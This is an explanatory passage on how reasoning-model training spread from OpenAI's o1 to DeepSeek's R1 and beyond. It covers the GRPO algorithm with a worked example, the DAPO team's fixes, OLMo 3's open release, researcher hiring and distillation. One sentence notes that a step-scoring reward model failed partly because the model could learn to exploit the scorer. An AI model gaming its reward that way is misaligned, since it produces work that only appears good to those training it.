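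The chart showed that reinforcement learning worked for reasoning and that more of it kept helping. The announcement also gave competitors a target: o1 solved 74 percent of the AIME problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. It did not explain the method. OpenAI described o1's chain of thought, the working the model writes before its answer, and printed a few examples, but hid the raw text from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

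Researchers could think of several methods that fitted the chart. A developer might train a second model to score every step of the reasoning, or have the model search through a tree of partial solutions. DeepSeek tried both and described the failures in *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, four months after o1's release. In the first method, steps were hard to define and to judge as correct or not, and the model could learn to exploit the scorer. The tree search had too many possible continuations to explore.

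DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method that it had largely developed before o1. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) had introduced the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath*, that February. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm then calculates

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

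and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A rare success therefore has a large effect, and the developer doesn't need a second model to estimate how good an answer should have been.

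DeepSeek applied GRPO to the base model of DeepSeek-V3. It used simple rules to reward the model, checking whether the final answer was right, whether code passed its tests, and whether the reasoning followed the required format. The model's AIME accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The output of this version, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 with additional stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, slightly above the 79.2 percent that DeepSeek listed for o1.

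It is hard to say how much time o1 saved DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released a preview of its own reasoning model by November 20, 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI's, which suggests that much of the work was already under way. o1 may have mattered most by convincing DeepSeek that a large run was worth paying for. Knowing the GPU-hours behind OpenAI's chart would have helped DeepSeek budget for that run, but the company would still have had to find out that tree search failed and simple rules worked.

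### What R1's paper gave others

DeepSeek published R1's weights and explained the method in outline, including the failed attempts, but it released neither the training data nor the training code. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describe in *DAPO* how far that took them. DeepSeek had reported that Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, reached 47 percent on AIME after reinforcement learning alone. Yu and colleagues ran GRPO on the same model and got 30 percent. They then added five changes:

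| Version, each including the changes above it | AIME score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36% |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38% |
| Penalize overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight, so long answers count for more | 42% |
| Replace questions whose answers are all right or all wrong | 50% |

The last change follows from the GRPO formula. If all 16 answers to a question are right, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. As the model improves, this happens more often and wastes more of each batch.

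To keep training stable, the usual setting lets one update raise a token's probability by at most a fixed share of its current value, typically 20 percent. A token with a probability of 1 percent can then rise only to 1.2 percent, so the model rarely learns to try something new. Yu and colleagues raised the limit to 28 percent so that unlikely tokens could gain probability faster. DeepSeek's longer account of R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, gave a limit of 10, or 1,000 percent, for the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, which is fifty times the usual value.

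The 47 percent target was useful because Yu and colleagues could tell from it that their 30 percent came from faults in their setup and not from the limits of the model. They still had to find the faults by experiment, and their final version passed DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps.

The *Nature* paper also reported that training R1-Zero and R1 took 147,000 H800-hours in total, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5 percent of the GPU-hours used for V3, so a rival that already had a good base model could see that this kind of training was affordable. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips to run 10,400 training steps, or 69 seconds per step, which a rival could use as a speed target. But the rival could not have calculated the reward rules or the limit of 10 from these totals.

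### What a fully open release documents

The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, in November 2025. Its report, *Olmo 3* (2025), comes with the weights, data and code for every stage, so it is a good list of what a training recipe contains. The last column shows which items an outsider could have worked out from aggregate figures alone.

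| Item in the OLMo 3 release | Could aggregate figures yield it? |
|---|---|
| Parameters, training tokens and compute | Yes, if enough other totals are known |
| Utilization | Yes |
| Batch size | Only with figures on speed and step time |
| Text sources and their shares | No |
| Code for filtering and removing duplicates | No |
| Layer-by-layer architecture | No |
| Optimizer settings and learning-rate schedule | No |
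| Separate data for later pretraining and long contexts | No |
| Post-training examples, reward rules and code | No |
| Checkpoints saved during training | No |

A single total leaves out much about the pretraining data. The institute collected about 9.3 trillion tokens and selected a mixture of 5.9 trillion. About 76 percent of the mixture was web text, 14 percent scientific PDFs and 7 percent code.

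The release also shows how published methods spread. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning uses GRPO with several changes from *DAPO*, so its developers didn't have to rediscover them.

### Hiring and distillation

Competitors can also get the same knowledge by hiring people who already know the method. In mid-2025, Meta hired several researchers who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, including Trapit Bansal and Shengjia Zhao. Someone who has run such training knows which ideas failed and which settings matter. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the company's speedup, though that may reflect extra staff more than knowledge from other companies.

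The other way is distillation, which can transfer much of a model's ability without revealing how its developer trained it. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on about 800,000 examples prepared mostly with its own reasoning models. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on AIME, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek trained the same model with reinforcement learning directly. Anyone who could collect enough of R1's answers could do something similar without solving the problems Yu and colleagues ran into.

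OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later said that web pages in V3's pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not added such text on purpose. Hiding o1's chain of thought would have made its reasoning harder to copy and, unlike leaving the values off the chart, withheld text a competitor could have trained on.
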